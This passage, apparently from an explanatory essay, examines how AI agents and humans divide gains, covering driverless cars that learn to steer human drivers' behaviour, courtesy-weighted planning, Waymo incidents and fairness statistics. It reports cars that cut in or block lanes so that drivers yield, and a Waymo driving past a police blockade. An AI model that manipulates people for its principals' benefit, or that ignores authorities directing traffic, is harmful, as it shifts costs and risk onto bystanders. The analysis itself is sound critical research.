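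Ten licensed drivers tried the method in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for ordinary driving, such as making progress and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, it was also rewarded for having a particular effect on the human driver.

| Effect the researchers rewarded | What the car did | How people responded |
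|---|---|---|
| The human slows down | Merged in front of them | Drove more slowly |
| The human moves left or right | Blocked two of the three lanes | Moved towards the free lane |
| The human goes first at a junction | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

All three effects were statistically clear. The manoeuvres emerged from the optimisation, and nobody programmed them. People moved in the intended direction, though they didn't respond quite as the model predicted.

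The human loses time in the first test and gains it in the third, although the car uses the same planning method in both. The designers' choice of reward determines who benefits, as it did with the two trustees that Dezfouli and colleagues trained. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars that plan this way as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, but a car can be more efficient for its passengers without saving anyone else time.

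### What if the driver doesn't give way?

The method assumes that the human treats the car's plan as fixed, guesses it correctly and chooses the best response to it. Sadigh defends this by pointing out that people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and that they can predict fairly well what a car will do over the next few moments. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work in adversarial situations.

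Drivers can easily become adversarial. Someone who speeds up to close a gap, out of annoyance or to discourage the next car, refuses to best-respond, much as people did when they faced extortionate programs in the prisoner's dilemma. Refusing lost both sides a few cents in those games, but on a motorway it could cause a crash, because the car began merging on the prediction that the driver would brake.

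Some drivers also care less about a close call. Sadigh therefore extended the method so that the car estimates each driver's priorities during the encounter. It inches into a junction, nudges towards the next lane or brakes slightly, then watches how the other driver responds. In simulation and in a user study, this identified the driver's style much more accurately than passive observation. But the other driver has to deal with a car drifting towards them, while the information mostly benefits the car's passengers.

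The information can also benefit the driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated driverless car first tests how fast a simulated human driver would like to go. If the driver wants to go fast enough, the car brakes as it nears the widest gap in the traffic, blocking the driver and prompting a lane change. The driver travelled about 20% faster as a result. A car that only observed the driver wrongly estimated, with high confidence, that the driver wanted to travel at no more than 19.86 metres per second. Blocking the driver also disturbed the surrounding traffic, though the researchers expect that other driverless cars could smooth that out.

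*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the same leader-follower planning to the road as a whole. Driverless cars prompt human drivers to change lanes, slow down or speed up so that more traffic fits on the road. To keep the calculation manageable, each car accounts for its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's behavior as fixed.

A program can model human drivers without trying to influence them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model of lane-changing decisions to individual drivers and used it only as a safety check. When the model predicted that a driver was about to pull out, the program replaced any action that would have led to a collision. About 14.5% of training runs in their simulator ended in a collision without the check, and none did with it.

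### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, warned that planning around people's reactions was making cars too aggressive. Such cars cut people off, or inched forward at junctions to go first. Anca Dragan, one of the developers of the 2016 method, was also part of this group. Their remedy was to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

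car's total cost = its own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative).

The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. When λ was low in the simulations, the car merged just in front of a human driver, who had to brake. At a higher λ it left a larger gap, and at an even higher λ the human didn't need to slow down. When the human was approaching a little faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At a junction, a selfish car turned left across the human's path, while a courteous one waited for the human to pass.

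The formula measures the inconvenience against an "alternative", and Sun and colleagues tried three. In the first, the car isn't on the road. In the second, it does everything it can to help the human. In the third, it carries on as it was. All three gave the same result for merges and left turns. They differed when a human wanted to turn right into the path of the car, which was coming from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the car slowed down and let the human go first. Under the third, the car went first, because the human would have had to wait anyway and so wasn't inconvenienced.

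The third alternative in effect treats a car as entitled to keep its current speed. None of the three is the pre-AI baseline, which would be how the human fared when another person was driving that car. But Sun and colleagues also suggest learning λ from human drivers, which comes close to that baseline because it makes the car as courteous as they are. When they added the courtesy term to a model of real motorway driving, its predictions moved significantly closer to what drivers had done. If people are already courteous to one another on the road, replacing some of them with purely selfish cars would probably leave the remaining drivers worse off.

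The car gets no credit for making the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and because a car that tried to reduce every burden on a human might become too cautious. They also suggest setting λ higher when the car has no passengers. An empty car loses little by waiting, an advantage no human driver could offer other people.

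### Measuring how selfish a driver is

A courteous car still has to predict which drivers will be courteous in return. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much people care about someone else's reward relative to their own, as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

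An egoistic driver has an angle near 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts both people's rewards equally and so maximises the total. An altruist, at 90°, counts only the other person's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, tries to come out ahead and so counts the other person's gain as a loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver would lose 2 points by braking to let an oncoming car turn, and that the other car would gain 5. Braking is worthwhile if 5 × sin φ exceeds 2 × cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 22°, so a prosocial driver brakes and an egoistic one doesn't.

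To estimate a driver's angle, the car calculates the path the driver would take at each of several angles and checks which path is closest to the one it observes. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. The table gives the error in predicting the cars' positions, relative to a model that ignores the interaction between drivers.

| How the model treats other drivers | Relative error |
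|---|---|
| No interaction between drivers | 1.000 |
| Interaction, with every driver egoistic | 0.947 |
| Interaction, with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Interaction, with the angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The reported overall improvement was 25%, about half of which came from dropping the assumption that drivers are egoistic. Estimating the angle during the encounter reduced the error by a further 8% compared with the best fixed angle. These results suggest that, even without estimating the angle, a car could predict people considerably better just by assuming that they care somewhat about others.

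Merging drivers appeared more competitive than those already in the lane. I doubt that competitive people do most of the merging. Someone whose lane is about to end has more reason to push in, so the angle presumably reflects a driver's situation as well as their character.

A car that can predict who will yield doesn't have to wait for every oncoming car to pass before it turns left. This saves time for its passengers and the people queuing behind it, but the considerate driver has to brake. If many cars use such predictions, considerate drivers will have to brake more often than selfish ones. This exploits considerate drivers, although a single encounter would look like ordinary politeness.

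Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers may want to give a cooperative car its own prosocial angle. They also say the user could set the angle, or it could become more competitive during merging. Owners who could set it would have an obvious reason to choose a low angle, since they would save a few seconds by making someone else wait.

### Cars that make room for others

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, used the same angle to train cars rather than to predict people's behaviour. Their simulated motorway had 4 driverless cars and 18 human-driven ones, and one of the human drivers needed to merge or exit. Each driverless car's reward combined its own progress with that of nearby vehicles, giving more weight to closer ones, and included a bonus if that driver succeeded.

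The driverless cars had to divide the work. One slowed to hold back the traffic behind it, while those ahead sped up, and the human merged into the gap. The researchers used an angle between purely selfish and purely altruistic, because neither extreme gave the best overall result. These cars' advantage over selfish ones was larger when the simulated human drivers were more aggressive.

Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that the car that slows down sacrifices some of its own utility, but they measure efficiency by the average distance that vehicles travel. That average doesn't show how much the car's passengers lose or what happens to the drivers held up behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down adds 3 seconds each to the trips of the driverless car and four cars behind it, and saves the merging driver 20 seconds. Total travel time falls by 5 seconds, although five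 vehicles lose time and only one gains. Avoiding a dangerous merge could well justify that, but the four drivers behind didn't choose to give up their time.

The cars' behaviour also depended on the drivers they had trained with. Those that trained among conservative drivers did worst when they later encountered aggressive ones. The researchers think this was because the conservative drivers had always let the merging car in, so the driverless cars had learned to rely on them to do it. An altruistic reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a car will learn to give way, because the drivers around it may always do so first. The simulated drivers followed standard traffic formulas that the researchers hadn't fitted to real people, so the result is only weak evidence about real roads, though it is a reason to check for the effect there.

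### When the car always stops

Self-driving cars could take advantage of people who yield, but the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted the reverse in 2018. He argued that pedestrians who know a car will always stop can cross whenever they like.

Even a small chance that a driver won't stop can deter a pedestrian from crossing. Suppose crossing immediately saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. If one human driver in a thousand would fail to stop, perhaps because they were looking at a phone, the pedestrian stays on the kerb. The 999 drivers who would have stopped get to drive through because of the one who wouldn't. A car that is certain to stop loses this advantage, as would a car that always waited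 at the bridge.

Pedestrians gain at the expense of the people in the car, who have to wait. If ten people step out during one trip and each stop takes 15 seconds, the passengers arrive two and a half minutes late, and so does anyone stuck behind them. At a marked crossing this may be fair, because the pedestrian often has legal priority and previously gave it up out of fear. Elsewhere, stepping out looks more like exploiting a predictable machine. The effect should be weaker while most cars still have human drivers, because someone who steps out in front of a driverless car may have to cross another lane where a human driver might not stop.

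A company can't easily get pedestrians to wait for its self-driving cars again, since they used to wait because they might be hit. It has more options with other drivers. A car can creep forward at a junction to signal that it is about to go, and still stop if the other driver does the same. However, drivers who learn that it always stops will ignore the creeping.

Researchers often describe cautious driverless cars as easy to take advantage of. Schwarting and colleagues write that caution leaves the cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers, and Valiente and colleagues agree, but neither group measured how often people cut in. The best figure Schwarting and colleagues cite comes from an analysis of crashes involving driverless cars in California. In 57% of them, a human driver rear-ended the driverless car, often after it had done something unexpected. This suggests that unexpected caution can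 be dangerous, but a driver who rear-ends another car gains nothing from it.

Caution can also make other drivers wait. *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the 2019 study, reports that driverless cars create bottlenecks at four-way stops by driving conservatively, which frustrates the people around them. In that case neither side gains time, although the caution reduces the chance of a fatal accident.

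### Robotaxis in 2026

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have since brought these problems to ordinary streets. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo, a robotaxi company, was expanding to 15 US cities while its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes at a junction behind two Waymos that didn't move, and eventually called the police. A human driver can usually wave, apologise or pull over, but the woman had nobody to negotiate with.

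Waymo's cars have also failed to wait when they should have. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a San Francisco video of a Waymo trying to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. California regulators banned the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. The company also recalled its cars for a software update, citing problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

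These incidents are weak evidence of how Waymo's software weighs its passengers' time against other people's. A car that sits through green lights or drives past a police blockade may have misread the situation. It needn't have modelled other people's reactions in the way researchers proposed in 2016 and 2019. To find out who systematically gains from robotaxis, a city would need records of who yielded and how long each side waited in thousands of uneventful encounters, which don't make the news.

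### Does safety assistance stop people taking turns?

Driving assistance can change how people treat each other even when humans drive every car. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 120 pairs of people. The partners in each pair drove cars by remote control toward each other on a single-lane road. Half the pairs drove palm-sized robot cars around a physical model landscape, and the other half drove virtual cars.

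One driver had to leave the road to avoid a crash, and driving off the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds. The bonus for each round started at $1.50 and shrank over time, and anyone who took more than 30 seconds got nothing. If an unobstructed run is worth b and leaving the road reduces that by c, two drivers who both leave the road get b − c each. Two who take turns leaving average b − c/2, so both do better.

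Half the pairs had autosteering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver didn't. Half could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!". The table shows how often the pairs without autosteering crashed or took turns, and how often those with it took turns.

| Share of rounds | Virtual, no messages | Virtual, messages | Physical, no messages | Physical, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
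| Crashes, no autosteering | 18.7% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, no autosteering | 15.3% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| Turn-taking, autosteering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only 15 pairs in each condition, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. But none of the 60 pairs with autosteering ever took turns. Autosteering also sharply reduced crashes and the number of messages people sent. Drivers gave way before the collision warning 37.9% of the time without autosteering and 6.6% of the time with it. One participant with autosteering explained that they were not "really concerned about the other driver".

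People nevertheless earned more with autosteering than in the pre-AI baseline, because they avoided crashes and lost little time by swerving late. They were also more satisfied with their own performance. But they lost the habit of giving way in the expectation that the other person would return the favour. This loss matters more if people carry their new habits into situations where the assistance doesn't work.

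The researchers also estimated social value orientation from each car's path. The share of purely self-interested behaviour rose from 19.4% without autosteering to 66.6% with it. Part of that rise may come from their decision not to count an automatic swerve as a benefit to the other driver, because the person steering hadn't intended it. The fall in early swerving and in messages is therefore better evidence that people had stopped paying attention to each other.

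Not all assistance has this effect. Shirado and colleagues report that autosteering also suppressed turn-taking in their group's 2023 experiment, but that automation helped people communicate and coordinate when it supported their own decisions. A system that warned drivers early and left the choice to them might prevent some crashes without removing the reason to take turns.

Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment, and knew it, so the experiment doesn't show who would gain if only one of them had autosteering. That could depend on what the other driver knows. Someone who has never heard of the system would probably swerve early to be safe, letting the assisted driver keep the road and collect b. But someone who knows that the assisted car always swerves in the end could stay on the road and collect b, as Millard-Ball's pedestrians step out in front of a car that always stops.

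## How to measure a fair division

Whether a division counts as fair depends on four choices: the baseline, what to count, whom to treat as a single party, and which statistic to use to combine the figures into one number. The first three determine the figures that go into the statistic. Changing any one of the four can reverse the verdict on the same data. The one-lane bridge example is small enough to check this by hand.

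### Five statistics at the bridge

Suppose n parties get x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Five common ways to summarise these payoffs are:

Sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Minimum = the smallest xᵢ

Nash product = (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ xᵢ)

Jain's index = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n × Σᵢ xᵢ²)

The sum is the joint score, and the minimum is the worst-off party's payoff. In the Nash product, dᵢ is party i's payoff at the disagreement point. This payoff is 0 for both cars at the bridge. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one member of a large group gets everything. With two parties, it can't exceed 0.5.

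Jain's index comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a 1984 report on computer networks. The index is 1 when all n parties get the same amount and 1/n when one party gets everything. If 10 of 100 people receive $2 each and the rest receive nothing, the index is 0.1.

The table applies all five to the bridge. The human's payoff comes first in each pair.

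| Over 100 encounters | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini | Jain | Human's change from pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans (200, 200) | 400 | 200 | 40,000 | 0 | 1 | – |
| AI car always first (100, 400) | 500 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −100 |
| Human first 34 times (202, 298) | 500 | 202 | 60,196 | 0.10 | 0.96 | +2 |
| Strict turns (250, 250) | 500 | 250 | 62,500 | 0 | 1 | +50 |
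| Human always first (400, 100) | 500 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.74 | +200 |

The AI car that always goes first gives a better result than two humans when measured by the sum, a worse one by the minimum, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index, and an equally good one by the Nash product.

All five measures ignore which party is which, so they give the same result whether the AI car or the human always goes first. Only the last column shows whether the human has lost 100 points or gained 200.

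The inequality statistics also score the third outcome below the first, although it gives both sides more than two humans got. A researcher who relied on them would reject a change that harmed nobody. For two parties, reporting both the Gini coefficient and Jain's index adds no information, because each depends only on the smaller share of the total, s. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 − s, and Jain's index is 1 / (2 × (s² + (1 − s)²)).

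Researchers who train groups of software agents use the same statistics. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. One builds fairness into the quantity that the agents maximise, and the other measures inequality separately and weighs it against the total. A common version of the first is α-fairness, which maximises

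Σᵢ xᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

or the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs when α is 1. If α is 0, this is the plain sum. At 1 it ranks outcomes as the Nash product does when the disagreement payoffs are 0, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. At the bridge, any α below 1 favours the AI car that always goes first, and any α above 1 favours the two humans. Whoever chooses α has therefore chosen the verdict.

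*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents in this way in two simulated apple-gathering games. Higher values of α mostly led to more equal shares, though training was less reliable when α was 1.5. *FairTest* (2026) tests trained agents for unfair outcomes by applying Jain's index to their total rewards. Ignoring who is who makes sense in this research because it rarely matters which of several similar programs got the most apples, but it matters a great deal when a person is paired with a machine.

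### Three baselines

The human's 100 points are more than the disagreement point, less than the pre-AI baseline, and 150 less than an equal split of the new total. The first comparison shows whether the human has a reason to cooperate with the AI car, the second whether the car's arrival left the human better off, and the third whether the two sides did equally well.

Most of the statistics also depend on which baseline counts as zero. The 1984 report proves that giving everyone the same extra amount raises Jain's index whenever the original shares were unequal. If both sides of the bridge received 100 points for turning up, the index would rise from 0.74 to 0.84 and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.30 to 0.21, although the cars behaved as before. An experiment that includes attendance fees in people's earnings will therefore look fairer than one that leaves them out.

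Jain's index and the Gini coefficient also can't be applied directly to gains and losses, because both need payoffs that aren't negative. Relative to the pre-AI baseline, the human has lost 100 points and the other side has gained 200. Jain's formula then gives 0.1, which is below its minimum of 0.5, and the Gini formula gives 1.5. The Nash product is more informative here. With 200 as the reference point for each side, it is −100 × 200 = −20,000, and the minus sign shows that one of the two has lost.

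The pre-AI baseline is the right one for deciding whether somebody gained from AI, but using it to judge fairness can preserve an old injustice. A driver who used to bully everyone else at the bridge might have scored 400. Taking strict turns with an AI car would cut that to 250. The driver's loss would be real, but few people would call the new arrangement unfair.

Each person also needs their own baseline. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) argues that most research measures AI's net effect, which makes it hard to tell who benefits. It separates how well people solve problems alone from how well they work with AI, and finds that the best at one are not necessarily the best at the other. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received advice from an AI, and they gained only where the AI was right and lost wherever it was wrong. An average gain could therefore include many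 people who would have done better alone.

### Counting more than payoffs

The 1984 report measures fairness in two steps, first choosing what to measure and then measuring how equal it is across users. Its main example is a network in which each user has a "window", or limit on how many packets of data they can have in transit at once. If two users on the same path have windows of 1 and 3 packets, they wait equally long for a response, so Jain's index for response time is 1. But one sends three times as much data as the other, so the index for throughput is 0.8.

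Shared kitchens have the same ambiguity. Suppose a person makes 18 of the 24 trips needed for six soups and the agent makes the other 6. Jain's index is 1 for the reward, which both receive in full, and 0.8 for the trips. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) measures workload by counting the tasks each agent completes, and requires the index for those counts to stay above a chosen level during training. That would stop an agent from leaving nearly everything to its partner, but also from doing nearly everything itself, which the person might prefer. Counting tasks also treats a hard task the same as an easy one.

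Adaptation is easy to miss because it often happens early. In the earlier driving example, the human had to learn that the AI car always goes, and each side lost 40 points in four collisions before the human began to yield. A researcher who discarded those encounters as practice would report the human's score as 96 instead of 56.

Risk is hard to measure because the harm may come long after the study ends. A crash that happens once in 10,000 encounters will probably not occur in a study of 100, so researchers have to count near misses or hard braking instead.

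### How much payoff is an hour of effort worth?

Sometimes it isn't necessary to convert between effort and payoff. Suppose the payoffs at the bridge leave out the annoyance of waiting. Before the AI car arrived, the human scored 200 and waited 60 times. If the human now goes first in 34 encounters, they score 202 but wait 66 times, so they are better off only if each extra wait is less bad than losing a third of a point. If they go first 40 times, they score 220 and wait 60 times, the same as before, so they are better off however annoying waiting is.

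When the two measures conflict, a researcher needs an exchange rate. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, estimated one by asking 200 people to act as managers. For each project, the participants chose between a human worker and an AI. They knew how accurate each was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. The researchers fitted a model in which the chance of choosing the human depends on

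b × (human's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + c × human's enjoyment.

The exchange rate, b/c, is the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. It was about 3.5, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human's enjoyment had to be about 35 points above neutral for participants to be equally likely to choose the human or the AI.

This rate was 3.0 when the worker would dislike the project and 4.1 when the worker would enjoy it, so participants gave more weight to sparing someone unpleasant work than to giving someone pleasant work. In a second study with 600 people, the rate rose from 3.0 for low-stakes projects to 6.1 for high-stakes ones.

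Collins and colleagues gave 21 language models the same choices, and most changed their exchange rate with the stakes far more than people did. For high-stakes projects, 11 models had rates above 20, high enough in this design that the more accurate worker would get the project however the human felt about it. If a company lets such a model assign its work, how people feel about their work may count for almost nothing on important projects.

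Even the human figures are hard to apply elsewhere. The participants were deciding for imaginary workers, and a point of enjoyment on this scale has no obvious equivalent in a kitchen or a traffic jam. A study of real work could let the people affected choose between more pay and less effort. If that is impractical, researchers can report the exchange rate at which their conclusion would reverse, such as the third of a point per wait at the bridge, and let readers judge whether the true rate is probably higher or lower.

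### Does a larger contribution justify a larger share?

An equal split can seem unfair when one side did most of the work. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) therefore applies Jain's index to each party's reward per unit of contribution, so someone who contributes twice as much can receive twice as much without lowering the index.

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar rule after a simpler one failed. Their participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery, where a simulated robot assigned the work. Each participant's teammate seemed to be human but was a program. The researchers first tried to equalise how much the two could use their skills and do the work they liked. They took the absolute value of any imbalance because they reasoned that it doesn't matter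 which of the two is treated unfairly.

The simulations predicted that this robot would earn the top fairness rating of 7. The six participants gave it 3.33 on average, not much more than the 2.67 they gave a robot that optimized only for efficiency. The most skilled participants resented losing the tasks they were best at. In earlier research, outside observers had approved of the same kind of equality, so team members may judge fairness differently from observers.

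The researchers then adopted a rule from the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, who held that a division is equitable when

person 1's outcomes / person 1's inputs = person 2's outcomes / person 2's inputs.

With seven new participants, the robot that followed this rule scored 5.00 for overall fairness and the efficient robot scored 4.86. Four participants were asked which robot they would work with again, and they split evenly. The samples are far too small to show that the new rule is fairer, but they show that a plausible formula can be a poor predictor of what people think is fair.

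Adams counted effort, education and experience as inputs. Chang and colleagues count capability, which would be generous to a machine. By their standard, an agent nine times as capable as its human partner would deserve nine times as much, even if the work was no burden to it.

Dividing pay by contribution can also hide a large loss. Suppose a translator used to earn $600 for a job that took ten hours. An AI now does nine tenths of the work, so its owner gets $540 and the translator gets $60 for the remaining hour. Both receive the same reward per unit of work, so Jain's index is 1, its maximum. The translator has lost $540 and gained nine hours, which is a good exchange only if they can use the time well enough to make up for the lost income.

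Contribution can't justify the 400–100 split at the bridge. The AI car's arrival added 100 points by ending the standoffs. If the car got credit for all 100, it would have 300 points and the human would still have 200. If one argued instead that every crossing needs both cars equally, each would get 250.

### Whose share is it?

The statistics also depend on who receives the AI cars' points. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each meet an AI car 100 times, and each driver ends up with 100 points, while the AI cars earn 400,000 in total. The Gini coefficient then depends on which people or companies those 400,000 points are assigned to.

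| Who receives the AI cars' points | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1,000 different passengers, with 400 each | 0.30 |
| One company | 0.80 |
| Nobody | 0 |

Each driver has lost 100 points in all three cases. The division looks perfectly fair in the last row because everyone included in the measure is equally badly off.

It is right to leave out points that reach nobody, as in the last row, and this fits how most people see machines. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. If an AI system had interests of its own, its share would count for its own sake. But researchers have to find out who collects a machine's earnings, because people's guesses aren't reliable. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that participants who don't know tend to believe whatever suits them.

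People on the human side may want different things. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who divides time between projects, with help from an AI, to achieve as many successes as possible. The firm pays for the AI on every project, so it wants the worker to put more effort into each one. The two disagree even when the worker knows exactly how good the AI is. A study that reports the human side's gains would have to specify whether it means the worker's or the firm's, and whether it has deducted the firm's spending on the AI.

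Measuring fairness across a whole population can give a different result from measuring it in a single pair. In the ultimatum game that Song and colleagues simulated, the AI proposer that did most to spread equal splits gave only a tenth of the money to anyone who would accept it, a division with a Gini coefficient of 0.4. This proposer would look unfair in an audit of individual deals in the first week but fair in a survey of the population much later.

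### Equal payoffs without fair play

Han and colleagues show why equal payoffs in symmetric games with two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are not evidence that an AI agent cares about fairness, although researchers sometimes treat them as such. In these games, both players get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. Their payoffs can differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects.

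They rescaled the payoffs so that each of these one-sided rounds creates a gap of 1. The average gap per round over a whole game is then

gap = |p − q|,

where p is the fraction of rounds in which the first player exploits the second, and q is the fraction in which the second exploits the first. If one player does this in three rounds out of ten and the other does it in one, the gap is 0.2. If each does it five times, the gap is zero, although every round was exploitative.

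This equation is true by arithmetic, and it held exactly in all 12,000 games between copies of the same model. Payoffs were equal in about 32% of the games. Equality was high both among pairs that kept defecting and earned little and among pairs that kept cooperating and earned a lot, and it was lowest among pairs in between. Changing the size of the payoffs changed how often the models cooperated but had no detectable effect on inequality, so a researcher who measured only inequality would have missed the change in behaviour.

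The bridge game is also symmetric with two actions, and its Gini coefficient of 0.30 reflects only the fact that the AI car went first every time. To test for a preference for fairness, researchers need to offer choices between divisions, as von Schenk and colleagues did. Their participants chose 30 times between an option that favoured themselves and one that favoured the other side. Because the totals varied, the researchers could distinguish people who wanted to share from people who wanted the largest total.

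### The price of fairness

A fairer division may leave less to divide. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the loss as

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair division) / highest possible total.

At the bridge, dividing the points equally doesn't reduce the total, because strict turns produce the same 500 points as letting the AI car always go first. Two humans earned only 400 because of standoffs, which the AI car can end without taking more than half. A company that compares its 500 points with the humans' 400 might wrongly conclude that equality reduces the total by 20%.

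Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis also prove how high the price can go when the parties can mix any of the available divisions and each could get the same maximum if the division favoured it completely. For n parties, the limits are

1 − (2√n − 1) / n, if the fair division maximises the product of the payoffs,

1 − 4n / (n + 1)², if it maximises the minimum.

These limits are about 9% and 11% for two parties, and 81% and 96% for 100 parties. Under these conditions, one person and one AI agent can always divide their gains fairly without losing much of the joint score, but a platform with many users may have to give up much more of it to be fair.

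The requirement of equal maximums matters because AI agents may be able to do far more with a resource than people can. Suppose an hour on a shared machine is worth $100 to an AI's owner and $1 to a human user. If they divide the hour so that both gain equally, each gets about 99 cents, and about 98% of the possible value is lost. If payments are possible, a better solution is for the owner to use the whole hour and pay the user, which can be fair without losing any of that value.

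The price of fairness also depends on the period over which researchers measure it. In the city with two routes, trips that are equally long for everyone take 16.4 minutes, about 11% longer than the best possible average of 14.8. If a planner controlled all the cars and rotated them between the routes, each person would take the slow road on about 40% of days. Over a few months everyone would average 14.8 minutes, so the price of fairness would be zero.

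In experiments, researchers can only compare the totals they observe. Teams in the virtual bakery completed 22% fewer cookies with the first fair robot than with the efficient one, and 11% fewer with the second. But in one of the apple games, agents trained with α-fairness seemed to gather slightly more than ordinarily trained agents and also shared more equally. A fair division can't exceed the highest possible total, so the ordinary agents must have fallen short of it. When training is imperfect, it may sometimes be possible to make agents fairer without reducing the total.

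The price of fairness is calculated from joint scores, so it doesn't show who loses points. If the AI car at the bridge switches to strict turns, the price is zero but its passengers lose 150 points. They may object just as strongly as if the joint score had fallen.

### What a study would have to report

A study should publish the separate payoffs first, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them but can't recover the payoffs from a statistic. For the bridge, the payoffs would fit in a short table.

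| What to report | At the bridge, over 100 encounters |
|---|---|
| Each side's payoff before and after the AI arrives | Human: 200, then 100. Other car: 200, then 400 |
| Each side's payoff if they fail to coordinate | 0 and 0 |
| Each side's burden, in its own units | Human's waits: 60, then 100. Other car's waits: 60, then 0 |
| Losses while people learn to work with the AI | None in the simple version, 40 points for each side if the human has to learn to yield |
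| Who receives the AI's payoff, after its costs | The car's passengers |
| How the AI treats different partners | It goes first against everyone |

If the study has more than one human participant, it should also report how many ended up below their own baseline. If half of them gain 50 points and the other half lose 50, the average change is zero even though half are worse off.

The last row of the table requires an additional test. Researchers could pair the agent with scripted partners that yield at different rates, and record each move to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

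Many experiments could answer the main question by adding a group in which pairs of people play the same game for the same stakes. In the property negotiation between business students and GPT-5, for example, a comparison with pairs of students would have shown how much of the students' shortfall was due to the AI and how much to being the seller.
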